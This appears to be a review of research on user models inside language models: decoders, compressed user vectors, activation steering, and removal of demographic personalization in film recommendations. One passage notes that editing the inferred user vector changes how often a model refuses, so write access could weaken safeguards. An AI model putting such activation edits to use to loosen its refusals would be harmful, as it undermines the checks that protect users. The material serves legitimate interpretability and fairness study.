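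Arora and colleagues also tried the method on user models. When a user wrote about lifting heavy weights at the gym, Llama put "Male" in the infobox, and they traced that word back to several neurons with gender-related descriptions. They call this dataset relatively contrived and leave the rest of the circuit to later work. They also found that Llama does not keep its inferences about a user at a fixed token position, which is a reason to give a decoder the whole message, as Choi and colleagues do.

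For their own test, Choi and colleagues traced circuits for groups of SelfDescribe users whom Llama assigned to the same country. They then searched each circuit by hand for the neurons that most influenced Llama's belief about the country, and chose 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

To decide how strongly to activate each neuron, they used its activations on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to find an extreme value that it passes only about once in ten million cases. They then set the neuron to a fraction $f$ of that value, with $f$ rising from 0.1 to 0.9, while Llama processed the user's self-description. They did not change the neurons during the request for an infobox or the reply. For example, if a user says she can't start her day without kimchi stew, driving the France neurons hard enough should make Llama write "France" as her country, although nothing in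 her message suggests it.

The neurons worked as intended, with Llama becoming more likely to name the target country as $f$ rose. The decoder's readings followed reasonably closely, and alignment was high for many combinations of original and target country. Neither decoder had seen such edits in training. The middle-layer decoder, which had failed at gradient steering, tracked the neurons as well as the all-layer decoder did.

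### What the neuron test supports

In the neuron test, the middle-layer decoder's reading changes when something other than an edit chosen with the decoder changes Llama's belief. This makes it less likely that the earlier gradient edits failed because the decoder was reading something unrelated to Llama's behaviour. The problem seems to lie in using the decoder to choose an edit. Such an edit may change the decoder's reading without changing Llama's belief, just as warming a thermometer's bulb by hand changes its reading without heating the room.

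The test also shows that at least some of the influential neurons lie in the first half of the network, because neurons above layer 15 cannot affect activations at layer 15. The researchers drove the neurons only while Llama processed the self-description, so the effect had to travel through later tokens to reach the infobox. The neurons therefore cannot have worked merely by making Llama more likely to write "France" at the moment of answering.

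This result is more relevant to monitoring than the success of gradient steering is, because the decoder's readings remained useful when something other than the decoder altered the activations in a way it had not been trained on.

However, the evidence covers only three target countries in one small model, and it again comes from infoboxes. The edits were also unnatural. Each neuron stayed within the range it reaches on ordinary text, but in normal use a whole set of them would hardly ever be close to their extremes on every token of a message about kimchi.

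The test also doesn't prove that the decoder reads the features that cause Llama's behaviour. Driving the France neurons early in the network probably leaves traces of France in many places, only some of which Llama uses to fill in the infobox. A decoder that picked up any of these traces would follow the behaviour just as well. The researchers also chose the neurons because they strongly influenced the answer, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. A more demanding version would drive neurons that respond to French topics but barely affect which country Llama assigns to the user. If the decoder still reported a French user, it would be tracking the subject of the conversation rather than Llama's belief about the user.

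## A single compressed user vector for reading and writing

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders only to read. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that trains for reading and writing together. The method compresses a model's beliefs about its user into 128 numbers. During training, it tests these numbers by adding them to a copy of the model that has never seen the conversation and checking whether the copy expresses the same beliefs.

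### How a belief passes from teacher to student

Suppose a user has asked Llama about trains from Leipzig to Prague. Two copies of Llama take part in the training, and the weights of both stay fixed. The *teacher* processes the conversation. The *student* receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as which continent they live on, and can do no better than guess. Holmov and colleagues take the teacher's residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the conversation, and multiply it by a matrix $A$, the *read map*:

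$$v = A\,h_T$$

The result $v$ is the user vector. A second matrix $B$, the *write map*, expands it to full length again, and the result goes into the student's activations at the same layer:

$$h_S' = h_S + B\,v$$

The student receives no other information about this user. The teacher receives the conversation but not the question, so the same 128 numbers must be used to answer questions about continent, gender, income and everything else.

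Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token (Raj 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*), so compressing it to 128 numbers is a 32-fold reduction. $A$ and $B$ each have 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, for a total of 1,048,576 trained parameters, or about 0.013% of the model's 8 billion. The columns of $B$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so $Bv$ has the same length as $v$.

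To get the correct answers, the researchers put the same question to the unmodified model with the conversation in view and record the probability $b_k$ that it gives to each value $k$. With $\hat b_k$ for the student's probabilities, training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over conversations and attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k b_k \log \frac{b_k}{\hat b_k}\right]$$

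For example, if the model gives male, female and non-binary probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the loss is 0.083. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Nobody has to label the users, because the model's own answers serve as the labels. These answers are stated beliefs, whereas Choi and colleagues labelled their data with revealed beliefs.

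### What the model has to answer

The questions cover 13 attributes with 44 possible values in total. Five attributes are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern the user's manner and attitudes, such as trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, emotional state and the kind of evidence the user prefers.

Language models tend to favour certain answer letters regardless of content. The researchers therefore ask each question in at least four layouts, arranged so that every value appears under every letter, and average the results. They report that 72% to 78% of layouts, depending on the model, agree with the majority answer for the same conversation. These figures overstate how stable the answers are, because a model that picked at random in four layouts would score about 69% with two values and 59% with three. Some attributes do much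 better, but the answers for others may be little more than forced guesses.

The corpus has about 58,000 texts, and 50,000 of them are used for training. Roughly 27,000 texts in the corpus are real conversations from WildChat, which supply natural variation in users' backgrounds. The other 31,000 are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, added because some attitudes are rare in ordinary chats. These prompts make up more than half of the corpus, which matters for some of the results.

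Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have their own trained pair of maps. The layer used for each model is the one where probes and steering worked best in tests on the unmodified activations, so any bias from this choice favours the baseline.

### Reading and steering results

To test reading, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which value the model itself considered most likely. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives rare values as much weight as common ones. Without this weighting, a probe could score well by always predicting the most common value. Llama, for instance, put 94% of users in the "university" group.

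To test steering, they averaged the user vectors for each of two values of an attribute, such as "male" and "female", and used the difference between the averages as the steering direction. They compared this with random vectors and with contrastive activation addition, a standard method that does the same calculation on the full activations. The test covered 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations each, and measured the flip rate, which is the share of multiple-choice answers that changed.

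| Model | Reading from user vector | Reading from full activations | Flip rate, user vector | Flip rate, full activations | Flip rate, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compressing the full activations into a user vector lowers reading accuracy by at most 4 points and never raises it, so someone who only wants to display a model's beliefs could use ordinary probes on the full activations. The method's advantage is in steering, where it amounts to 57 percentage points for Llama, 23 for OLMo and 13 for Qwen. Qwen's answers flip more than a quarter of the time even when the vector is random.

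A flip can also be a small change, such as a move from 53% to 47%, because the test included conversations in which the model's preferred value led by as little as 5 points. The average shift in probability was 0.31 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen and 0.18 in OLMo. By this measure Qwen responded at least as much as Llama, although far fewer of its answers flipped.

Success also varied by attribute. Trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors flipped in 86% to 100% of cases in all three models. Continent flipped in 75% of cases in Llama, but only 32% in OLMo and 18% in Qwen. Continent has six possible values and the other two attributes have two each, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, continent was the hardest attribute to change in two of the three models, and where they live is one of the things users would most want to correct.

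### Where the steering advantage comes from

The difference between 78% and 21% is easy to misread as evidence that the model stores its user in a compact form. Because the read map is linear, averaging the user vectors gives the same result as averaging the activations and then applying $A$. The edit made with the user vector is therefore, before scaling,

$$B\,(\bar v_{\text{target}} - \bar v_{\text{source}}) = BA\,(\bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{source}})$$

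The bracketed difference on the right is the direction the baseline uses. The new method multiplies this difference by $BA$, a matrix trained to change the answers to these same questions, while the baseline had no such training. A fairer baseline would learn its directions with the same loss but without compressing them to 128 numbers. Comparing the two would show whether the compression itself contributes anything.

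Holmov and colleagues tested the write map separately by keeping the user vectors and replacing $B$ with a random matrix that also had orthogonal columns. The trained map did better for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. This confirms that it matters where the difference is written. But a random $B$ turns any fixed difference into a random direction of the same length, so the test comes close to repeating the comparison with random vectors. Writing the difference back along the directions that $A$ reads from would be a more informative test.

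Using the same direction for reading and writing may work less well than using separate ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions, from that of a good classifier of a concept to the plain difference between averages. It tested three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on truthfulness and sentiment. The direction that read a concept best was never the one that steered it best. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference. A method with separate maps for reading and writing can use a different direction for each, which may be its most useful feature.

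Sadeghi and Becker also compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Holmov and colleagues instead tried several strengths for each method and reported the one that produced the most flips among those where the model still chose a letter in at least 85% of cases. The strengths they tried included edits as large as the activation vector. A model can still choose a letter when its prose has become much worse, so the flip rates don't show how much the edits damaged the model's output.

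Even a careful check can miss such damage. For four models, Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about 10 points on average on a school mathematics test that was not used to choose them, though most of the individual drops could have been due to chance. The steering effects held up almost perfectly on new data. The high flip rate in Llama is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of choosing the best strength, but the side effects of steering could be large.

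### Changing one belief moves others

When Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other twelve also changed. At that rate, correcting a user's gender on a dashboard would alter four or five other entries on average. The edit is still selective, since the targeted attribute flipped in 78% of cases. But the untargeted answers changed more often than the targeted ones did under the baseline, where only 21% flipped.

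Some of these changes may be reasonable, such as a higher income estimate for a user with a university education. Others arise because the directions overlap. The directions for four attributes, including trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors, were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean the same direction). Moving the slider for one of these attributes therefore changes all four in effect.

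Holmov and colleagues take the overlap to mean that the model organizes these attributes along a single axis. But the overlap could also come from the corpus, which combines ordinary chats with adversarial prompts. A direction that only separated these two kinds of text would predict several attitudes at once. Training on ordinary chats alone would show whether the overlap persists.

Leakage of this kind is common in steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and measured the effect on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 37%, which counts changed answers. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and steering toward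 one behaviour sometimes increased a second, while steering toward the second decreased the first. An average leakage rate is therefore a poor guide to what a particular correction will do, and a dashboard designer would have to measure the effect of every slider on every other attribute.

### The training target and the test share a format

The method learns to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the steering test counts changes in the same kind of answer. Like Llama's infobox entries, these answers are weak evidence about the advice the model gives. For most attributes, the only evidence about open-ended replies is a few examples in which the edit changed a story's protagonist or which film the model recommended.

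The film example is stronger evidence, because a model can recommend a different film without naming the user's attribute. But a handful of examples doesn't show how often this works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap across the field, where researchers mostly evaluate steering with multiple-choice questions.

Studies that tested both multiple-choice and free-form answers disagree on how well steering effects carry over between them. Raj had a model from another company grade free-form answers from four steered models, again including Llama 3.1 8B. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction slightly raised the hallucination score, even though those edits had been chosen because they worked on multiple-choice questions. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering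 a model's personality had little visible effect on open-ended answers, perhaps because the scenario in the prompt overrode it. But *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the best method for multiple choice was usually also the best for free-form answers. The user vector might therefore keep its lead over the baseline in ordinary conversation, even if both effects were much smaller there.

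Specific facts may be harder to write into a model's activations than attitudes. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored a user's statements as fixed shifts in the activations of two Qwen models and added them back in a later conversation. At best, 15% of replies properly used a stored fact such as a dog's name, compared with at least 96% when the fact was in the conversation. Stronger shifts mostly made the model repeat the name over and over. Storing broad leanings, such as being vegetarian, had a modest effect within a narrow range of strengths.

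Jumle explains this by how attention works. When a fact is in the conversation, attention computes what it implies for each new question, whereas a fixed vector can contribute only what is the same for every question. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the user vector might one day serve as an editable memory, but it is fixed in the same sense. Jumle's result may not transfer, because the user vector comes from a different training procedure. If it does, the vector may be better suited to storing a leaning such as "trusts AI" than a fact such as "lives in Lebanon", which has different consequences for a question about taxes than for one about the weather.

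The training target has its own weakness, because a model's answer to a direct question may leave out information that the model has. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, steering a model toward the user's true age group made its explicit statements about the user's age more accurate, which suggests that the model had not been using all the information it had picked up. A user vector trained on direct answers would miss the same information. It could instead be trained on the revealed beliefs that Choi and colleagues measured, but this would require generating and judging many more answers.

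Holmov and colleagues found that what the model infers about a user's intent affects how often it refuses, so write access to the user vector is also a safety risk. Refusals are the only kind of ordinary reply for which they measured an effect. For now, the risk comes mainly from people who can run the model themselves, and they could already weaken its safeguards by retraining it. A company that let its users edit their profiles would create a new risk. It could lock the sensitive attributes and let users edit the rest, but with 37% leakage, a permitted edit might also change a locked attribute.

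### The average user

User vectors from different conversations are similar. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector is 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the model, so only about a fifth of a typical vector is specific to the user ($1 - 0.89^2 \approx 0.21$). Holmov and colleagues call the mean vector the model's default user. In all three models, the probes classify it as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, but only the last with high confidence.

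This describes an average, which may differ from what a model assumes about someone it knows nothing about. Choi and colleagues found that, without any cue, Llama's answers tended to presuppose a user in the United States. The probes, however, classified Llama's mean vector as European. The two studies used different conversations and measured beliefs differently, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Holmov and colleagues expect that the corpus shaped their default. Reading the user vector after a bare greeting would be a more direct test.

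### Carrying beliefs from one model to another

Since all three models have user vectors of the same length, Holmov and colleagues could compare them. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when conversations with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across pairs of models, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. The researchers conclude that independently trained models represent their users in a similar geometry.

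Although the models were trained independently, all three read maps were trained on the same conversations and the same 13 questions, and the models' most common answer was the same for 8 of the 13 attributes. Some of the similarity could come from this shared task. Comparing the alignment with that of the full activations would indicate how much the read maps added.

In a second test, the researchers tried to transfer beliefs from one model to another. They took the average user vector for each value in two models and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of averages. They then rotated individual user vectors from the first model into the space of the second, using only cases where the models held different beliefs about the same user. The second model's probe decoded the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

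The study describes this as the second model adopting the first one's belief, but the test did not show that. The researchers only ran the second model's probe on the rotated vectors and never wrote them into the model itself. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transfer between models better than steering directions do. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance accuracy, while a transferred steering direction kept 44% to 93% of its effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. A belief that the second model's probe can recognize in about half of cases may therefore change that model's answers less often when written into it.

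## Removing or strengthening personalization without a decoder

A user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration and later asks for a film may get different suggestions from one who mentions a birthday party. Researchers can study that difference inside a model without training a decoder, by running the model on both conversations and subtracting one set of activations from the other. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses the difference in activations to measure implicit personalization and then to suppress it.

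### Film recommendations from matched conversations

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios, each a conversation of five exchanges in several versions. In the cued versions, every user message contained one cue for a group, such as a food or a hobby, chosen from the types of stereotypical item that Neplenbroek and colleagues had compiled. The neutral version replaced the cues with fillers not associated with any group and kept the topics of the assistant's turns the same. No version named the group. The cues covered nine groups: Black, Asian and White users, men and women, and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films, which was put to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

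The researchers measured the change in recommendations in two ways. To compute the *semantic distance*, they looked up the films' plot summaries, used a text-embedding model to turn each list of summaries into a vector, and took 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors for the cued and neutral lists. This measure picks up any change of theme, even one unrelated to the cue. For the *tagged share*, GPT-4o labelled each film as associated with a group or neutral, following written definitions under which *Moonlight* counts as Black and Studio Ghibli films count as Asian. The shift is the share of films with the relevant tag in the cued list minus the share in the neutral list, so if three of five cued films and one of five neutral films have the tag, the shift is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A team member independently labelled 90 films and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the race labels and 83% of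 the gender labels, but only 63% of the age labels, so the age results are less reliable.

Cues for Black users and for children shifted the recommendations in all five models, but cues for White users shifted them in none, perhaps because the models' neutral lists already resemble what they would recommend to a White user.

### The activation contrast

Let $x$ be the request for films and $A_L(C, x)$ the residual stream in layer $L$ at the last token of the request, after conversation $C$. The *activation contrast* is

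$$\Delta A_L = A_L(C_{\text{cue}}, x) - A_L(C_{\text{neutral}}, x)$$

and its normalized size is

$$s_L = \frac{\lVert \Delta A_L \rVert}{\lVert A_L(x) \rVert}$$

where $A_L(x)$ comes from the request alone, without any conversation. Dividing by it makes layers comparable.

To choose the layers, Yan and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on the neutral conversation but replaced the last token's activations in one layer with those from the cued conversation. Then they checked how far the model's prediction for the first token of its answer had moved toward the cued prediction. The score for a layer is

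$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{cue}})}{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{cue}}) + 0.005}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the cued and neutral predictions are 0.20 apart and patching reduces the gap to 0.05, the layer scores about 0.76. They repeated this for every layer and averaged $s_L$ over the ten highest-scoring ones.

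As described, this test favours late layers. After the last layer's attention step, no more information arrives from other tokens, so a patch there reproduces the cued prediction even if an earlier layer produced the whole effect. A high score therefore shows that the cue's effect passes through a layer, but not that it originates there.

The size of the contrast often correlated with the size of the behavioural shift. For cues suggesting a Black user, the correlation with the tagged share was between 0.72 and 0.85 in all five models. The highest correlation, 0.87, was between Asian cues and semantic distance in Llama 3 8B. For White cues, which changed no model's recommendations, the correlation with semantic distance was at most 0.34. Larger shifts generally went with higher correlations, but for adult cues the correlation was close to zero in Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, even though both models'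 recommendations shifted.

Some correlation is expected, because the researchers measure the contrast at the token from which the model begins its answer. If the activations there barely differ, the answers will usually be similar too. The measure is also of limited practical use as a monitor because it requires a neutral twin of the conversation. Researchers can write one for an experiment, but none exists for a real user's chat.

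### Two cues at once

Real users give off several cues at a time. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote conversations with two cues for one attribute and two for another, along with versions in which fillers replaced one of the pairs. They tested whether the contrast for the mixed conversation, $v_{AB}$, could be built from the contrasts for the versions with only one kind of cue:

$$v_{AB} \approx a\,v_A + b\,v_B$$

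If the two internal signals added exactly, both weights would be 1 and there would be no remainder. For race and gender in Llama, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The remainder was 30% to 42% as long as the mixed contrast, depending on the model and the pair of attributes. With only one of the two signals, it averaged 56%. So the model's activations carry both cues, and the two signals add approximately.

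Two cues together shifted the recommendations less than the sum of their separate shifts. In the three models where this was measured, the combined shift in semantic distance was 28% to 38% below that sum. For example, if cues for a Black user move a list by 0.30 and cues for a woman move it by 0.20, both together might move it by 0.35, which is 30% below the sum of 0.50.

The distance measure could produce such a shortfall. Rewording a conversation may change a few films regardless of the cue, and a distance can't be negative. In the example, suppose rewording accounts for 0.15 of every distance. The cues then contribute 0.15 and 0.05, and even if these add exactly, the measured distance for the mixed conversation is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.35. The sum of the two separate distances, 0.50, counts the effect of rewording twice. This problem affects the tagged share less because the share can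 fall as well as rise. For the first attribute in each pair, the share's average departure from exact addition was only −0.0007. The claim that behaviour compresses the two signals therefore depends heavily on how one measures behaviour.

The effect of one cue sometimes depended on the others. In Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of race-tagged films by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but by 10 when they suggested a man. Only 12 of 405 such comparisons were significant, and none of the 12 were in Mistral 7B or Qwen3 8B.

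### Projecting a direction out

To suppress one cue's influence, Yan and colleagues averaged its contrasts over many conversations, subtracted the part that pointed along the other cue's direction, and scaled the result to length one. With $\hat v$ for this direction, the edit is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the edit is a *projection*, which deletes the component of *h* along $\hat v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and the cue's direction is $\hat v = (1, 0)$. Then $\hat v \cdot h = 3$, and the edit gives (0, 4). At $\alpha = 5$, it gives (3 − 15, 4) = (−12, 4), so instead of removing the component, the edit reverses it and makes it four times as large.

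Exact removal can also overshoot, because setting the component to 0 goes past neutral if the neutral conversation would have produced (1, 4). *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used affine concept editing, which sets the component to a reference value instead of zero. When realistic details such as a company's culture were added to hiring prompts, models invited applicants to interviews at rates that differed by up to 12% between groups, and instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this. Editing the race and gender directions brought the differences below 2.5% in every case and typically below 1%.

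### What removal did to the recommendations

Yan and colleagues tested removal on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, using three pairs of attributes and targeting each attribute in turn, for a total of 18 settings. The tagged share fell significantly in only seven settings. By semantic distance, removal seemed to work in 15, because the lists moved away from those that the targeted cue produced on its own, but any edit that changes a list tends to do that, so the tagged share is more informative. The table shows the seven significant decreases in percentage points.

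| Model | Attribute removed | Other attribute cued | Exact removal | Strength with the largest drop | Instruction to ignore the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race | Gender | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | Age | −0.5 | −3.9 | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Age | Gender | −1.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race | Gender | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
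| Qwen3 8B | Race | Age | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender | Age | +1.8 | −3.0 | +0.7 |

On a list of five films, a drop of 16.9 points means almost one fewer gendered film. Llama's drop of 3.0 points means about one fewer in every seven lists. All the largest drops except Llama's came at strengths of 4 or 5, where the edit reverses the signal. The researchers picked the best strength for each setting after seeing the results, so these are best-case figures. With exact removal, only three of the 18 settings showed a significant drop: age in Mistral and both race settings in Qwen.

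The effect in Qwen depended on which direction was edited. In a repeat of the two settings, exact removal of race lowered the tagged share by 6.0 and 1.8 points, while equally large edits along random directions raised it by 0.9 and 0.5 points.

The study reports that removal was up to 9.2 times as effective in Qwen as telling the model to ignore demographics. That ratio comes from semantic distance in a setting where the instruction had almost no effect (0.006, compared with 0.055 for removal). In Llama, the instruction clearly worked better for gender and age when measured by the share of tagged films. It lowered that share by 5 to 8 points in all four of those settings, while removal raised it slightly.

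Removing one attribute sometimes changed another, as did edits to the compressed user vector. In Mistral, removing gender lowered gendered films by 16.9 points and left race-tagged films almost unchanged (+0.4). In Qwen, removing race also lowered age-tagged films by 10.4 points, and removing gender lowered age-tagged films by 12.8 points, four times as much as it lowered gendered films, so a dashboard for Qwen couldn't offer separate switches for these attributes.

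Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at strength 5. MMLU is a poor measure of recommendation quality, and the recommendations changed much more than the scores did. With exact removal, 76% to 89% of the films matched the unedited list, but at strength 5 only 39% to 59% did.

### A good reading did not predict good control

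In Mistral, how well an attribute's reading tracked personalization was a poor guide to whether removing that attribute would reduce it. For Black cues, the size of the contrast correlated at 0.72 with the shift in tagged films, yet removing the race direction didn't reduce race-tagged films. For male cues, the correlation was −0.16, but removing the gender direction produced the largest reduction in the study. The comparison is rough because the tests used somewhat different conversations.

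One likely reason is that the reading uses each conversation's own contrast, while the edit uses an average over many conversations. When the researchers tried to rebuild a mixed contrast from another conversation's single-cue contrasts, over 90% of its length remained unexplained. The average direction therefore leaves out most of what the cues did in any one conversation, but it can be applied to a new conversation without a neutral twin.

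It is also unclear whether the direction represents a belief about the user or just the topic of the conversation, since Kwanzaa is both a topic and a cue about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that in real conversations, topics explained differences between models' answers better than inferences about demographics did. Yan and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the topic from a belief about the user, and don't claim that the model infers an identity before it answers.

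There is some evidence that more than topic is involved. Removing directions derived from conversations that stated the user's demographics still increased semantic distance in all nine combinations of model and attribute pair. In one Qwen setting, removing such a direction lowered age-tagged films by 15.5 points, whereas removing the direction derived from implicit cues had failed to lower them. But any change in the output can increase semantic distance, and the size of the effect varied a lot with the source of the direction.

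Even a complete change in behaviour would not prove that the information is gone. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, but the activations still differed between the groups, and steering along this difference changed decisions much more in one direction than in the other. Adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning could also exploit this difference. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still recover the user's group after their edit.

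### Attention heads that carry a user's preferences

Other researchers want to strengthen personalization for users who have supplied examples of what they like. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for the *attention heads* responsible for personalization. Each attention module has several heads, and each head carries its own selection of information from one token to another.

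In their experiments, the model receives a profile based on the user's past texts and a new task, such as writing a headline for an article. Because the benchmark includes the headline $y^*$ that the user actually wrote, the researchers can measure the model's average surprisal at that text, $\mathcal{L}$. They then switch off one head *k* at a time and calculate its *preference contribution score*:

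$$\mathrm{PCS}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\text{without } k}) - \mathcal{L}(M)\big]$$

Here *M* is the model, and the average is over many examples. A head scores high if removing it makes the user's real headline less probable, and the highest-scoring heads are the *preference heads*.

The score measures a causal effect, but the effect may have little to do with preferences, because switching off a head that helps the model write any headline would also raise the surprisal. Subtracting the same score measured without the user's profile in the prompt would show how much of the effect depends on the user.

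To strengthen personalization, the researchers run the model twice for each token, with the preference heads on and with them off, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\ell = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{on}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{off}}$$

Here $\ell$ stands for the *logits*, the scores the model converts into probabilities for the next token, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose a user likes dramatic headlines, and the model is choosing between "slams" and "criticizes". With the heads on, both words score 2, so each has a 50% probability. With the heads off, "slams" drops to 1 and "criticizes" stays at 2. At $\gamma = 1$, the new scores are 3 and 2, and the probability of "slams" rises to 73%.

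Zhang and colleagues' results on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and prediction tasks, are mixed, although they describe the gains as consistent. They compared their method with three others that also contrast two predictions. When Mistral 7B wrote news headlines, word overlap with the user's own headline was 0.154 with their method and 0.136 with the best alternative. With Llama 3 8B, the lead was only 0.179 to 0.177. For titles of scholarly papers, their method came last with all three models. With Qwen2 7B, it was much better than the others at tagging films (39% accuracy against 24%) but had the largest error in predicting product ratings.

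The comparison also doesn't include ordinary generation, so it can't show whether amplifying the heads is better than leaving the model unchanged. When people judged 100 pairs of headlines, they preferred the new method in 40% of cases and one of the alternatives in 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The preference heads found for different users hardly overlapped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each user's preferences work through different heads, and they group similar users to get more stable results. But noisy scores could also make the heads found differ between users. Finding the heads twice, from separate halves of one user's texts, would help distinguish these explanations.

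Part of the noise may come from the profiles, since much of what a person writes would be the same whoever wrote it. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) filters a user's texts before calculating a steering direction. It compares the probability the model gives each token with and without the user's other texts. It turns the tokens that those texts make much more probable into a short description of the user's preferences, then calculates the direction from that description. The paper reports that this improved two existing steering methods.

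### Letting users set the strength

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let users control the steering. They steered along the weights of linear probes, as the 2024 dashboard did, but for preferences such as luxury or a small budget. Fourteen people planned gifts, holidays and meals with four versions of a chatbot based on Gemma 2 9B. The first let users set the steering strength with a slider from −100 to 100. The second set it beforehand from the user's choices between pairs of answers, and the third adjusted it according to the user's reactions in the conversation. The fourth had no steering, so users had to state their preferences in words.

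The researchers mapped the slider's ends to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so it could not push the model to extremes. Such limits matter because, as *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found, most traits became more visible only up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout.

Before the tasks, participants rated their own preferences. With the slider, the chatbot's suggestions correlated with these ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.11 without steering. The correlation was higher still, at 0.59, when participants chose between pairs of answers, but steering can't be the main reason, because its strength in that version had almost no correlation (0.04) with what the chatbot suggested. What participants wrote to the chatbot probably explains much of the result. One participant who wanted luxury gifts, for example,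 ended up with a strong setting for cheap ones and had to correct it by asking for "reputable or designer options".

Participants didn't report significantly more satisfaction or control with any steered version than with the unsteered one, but they expected steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. Every participant gave a steered version the highest rating for likely future use: six chose the slider, five the version that learned from conversation, and three the calibrated one. This is limited evidence for steering because three of the four versions were steered, and Bo and colleagues call the unsteered version a weak baseline, since users got no help writing prompts.

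The interviews are more informative about what people want. Some liked the slider because they could set a price level once and discuss everything else in words. Others preferred not to think about settings. When the chatbot displayed the preference it had learned, one participant said "it felt judgy", and another wanted to be able to edit it. People reacted to the 2024 dashboard in much the same way, although this chatbot inferred nothing more sensitive than taste in restaurants.

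### Removing an inference and following a preference

Removing personalization is harder to verify than strengthening it. A user who moves a slider toward cheap restaurants can see whether the suggestions get cheaper and correct the chatbot if they don't, but someone whose race has influenced a list of films can't see the list she would otherwise have received, so she may not notice if removal fails. Removal also needs stricter tests, because an unwanted inference should have no effect on the answer, while a strengthened preference only needs to come through more clearly.

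The same arithmetic can remove or strengthen personalization. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) runs a model with and without information about the user and multiplies the difference between the two predictions by an adjustable factor. A positive factor strengthens the information's influence, and a factor of −1 cancels it. This works when the information is separate from the request, as with a saved profile. It doesn't help when the user's question contains the cue, because leaving out the cue would also leave out part of the question. Yan and colleagues' projection is meant for such cases, but it depends on finding a direction that contains the inference and little else.

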